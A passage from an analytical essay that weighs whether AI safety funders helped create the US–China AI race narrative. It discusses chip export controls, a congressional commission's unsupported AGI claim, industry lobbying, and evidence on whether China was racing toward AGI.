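The Cairo Review starts the chain earlier, with "compute governance," the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware it needs. It credits AI alignment circles with popularizing the idea, citing Nick Bostrom's early papers and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The Cairo Review says a general worry about misuse turned into a specific worry about China in 2021 and 2022. That looks too late, because CSET was already writing in 2019 about how to keep a chip advantage over China. The essay also says, without giving an example, that former CSET officials "heavily influenced" Jake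 Sullivan's thinking. They may well have, but Sullivan also drew on a wider enthusiasm in Washington for choke points, technologies that a few countries can cut off.

### Lovely's case against the commission

Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, accuses different people than these critiques do, though it is often grouped with them. In November 2024 a congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely searched the commission's 793 pages and 344 endnotes for support and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned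 of a Soviet lead in missiles and the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental ones.

Lovely shows that the commission made a claim and recommended a policy but gave no evidence connecting the two. He also shows that Reuters spread the claim by printing Helberg's words without challenging them. He argues that a report of this size should have included the evidence if the commission had any, but he doesn't claim to know that China isn't racing.

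No safety donor appears in this chain. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company, according to Transformer. FLI's president was among the people who attacked the idea of a Manhattan Project, as were Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks a few months later. SCSP, Schmidt's institute, had used the same comparison six months before the commission did. It could have helped make the idea respectable, but that is a guess based on the dates.

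### Three replies

Defenders of the funders can argue that the US–China rivalry came first. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. CSET opened two years later, in 2019. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the technology conflict to the trade war of the first Trump administration. It also reports that both parties in Congress welcomed the later chip controls and that Republicans wanted more.

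A statistical study, *The China Backlash* (Geyiktepe and Rodrik, 2026), partly supports this reply. It used software to measure how often and how favorably China was discussed in American presidential and congressional records, newspapers, social media and think tank reports. Presidents' language about China has grown steadily more negative since the early 2000s, but Congress, the media and think tanks were already negative in the decades before that. Geyiktepe and Rodrik found no evidence that presidents set the national tone, and concluded that narratives about China spread from the bottom up.

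The hostility is therefore much older than any AI safety grant. But the study covers China in general rather than AI, and its second finding is less favorable to the funders. If presidents adopt language from others, including think tanks, funding think tanks is a sensible way to change what presidents say.

The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test. Most of the officials with ties to safety funders left, and people with ties to venture capital and defense technology replaced them. If safety money had been sustaining the race framing, the framing should have weakened. Instead, Trump's officials made "dominance" the official goal, then relaxed limits on chip sales to China and justified this as a way to win. The framing did not depend on the officials tied to safety funders, but the chip controls weakened after they left, at least until late 2026.

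The second reply is that the funders warned against seeking superiority, as Danzig's report and the 2019 grant explanation show. Khan's Senate testimony also recommended working with China, alongside the controls, to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't want a race, but it does little to rebut the claim that its money led to one, because officials adopted the controls and mostly didn't act on the confidence-building. Nor does the reply help Schmidt, who openly wanted the government to try harder to win. Readers in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* objected to counting him as a longtermist just because he talks about existential risk. The charge against safety funders is much stronger if his money counts as safety money, though his funding for SCSP probably shouldn't.

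The third reply is that industry pushed the race story harder and with more money. Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI were among the companies that called for more and won contracts. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language about global competition in Google's response. The super PAC Leading the Future alone raised over $100 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in total.

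Two broader reviews describe many promoters of the US–China AI race narrative. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how it grew from an occasional talking point into one that government, the military and technology companies built into joint initiatives. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and concluded that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the framing because they see AI as key to national security. The critics they reviewed also point to the commercial interests of technology firms and defense contractors. Their literature review reports what writers believe about the causes without measuring them, and neither work isolates the effect of safety donations.

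Although the industry is large, its lobbying can't explain the export controls on chips, the policy with the best evidence of safety-funded influence. Companies mostly used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, government contracts and cheaper data centers. Much of the industry opposed tighter export controls, including Nvidia and a trade group whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic supported them, but it was a small company in 2022.

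On balance, safety funders paid to train some of the people who gave the US government controls, its most effective tool for competing with China, but they didn't create the race. Some controls would very likely have come without their funding.

### Whether American policy made China race

The charge also requires that American talk and controls pushed China into a race it wouldn't otherwise have entered. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to join if the story of a race takes hold. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the idea that China is racing to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. He also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, so the two findings are not independent.

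There is decent evidence that Beijing wasn't racing toward AGI when Americans began saying so. The growth targets in its 2017 plan look like ordinary industrial policy. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Transformer also found no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a national AGI project would require. In a comment on Lovely's article, Gwern relayed that the podcaster Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, had returned from Shanghai and Beijing saying there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. The people Hsu met expected China to catch up cheaply a few years after the Americans.

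The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's newest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI. This could be a response to American pressure, but the government might have included it anyway after watching four years of rapid progress.

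The clearest documented harm is a smaller one, to people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for those advocates.
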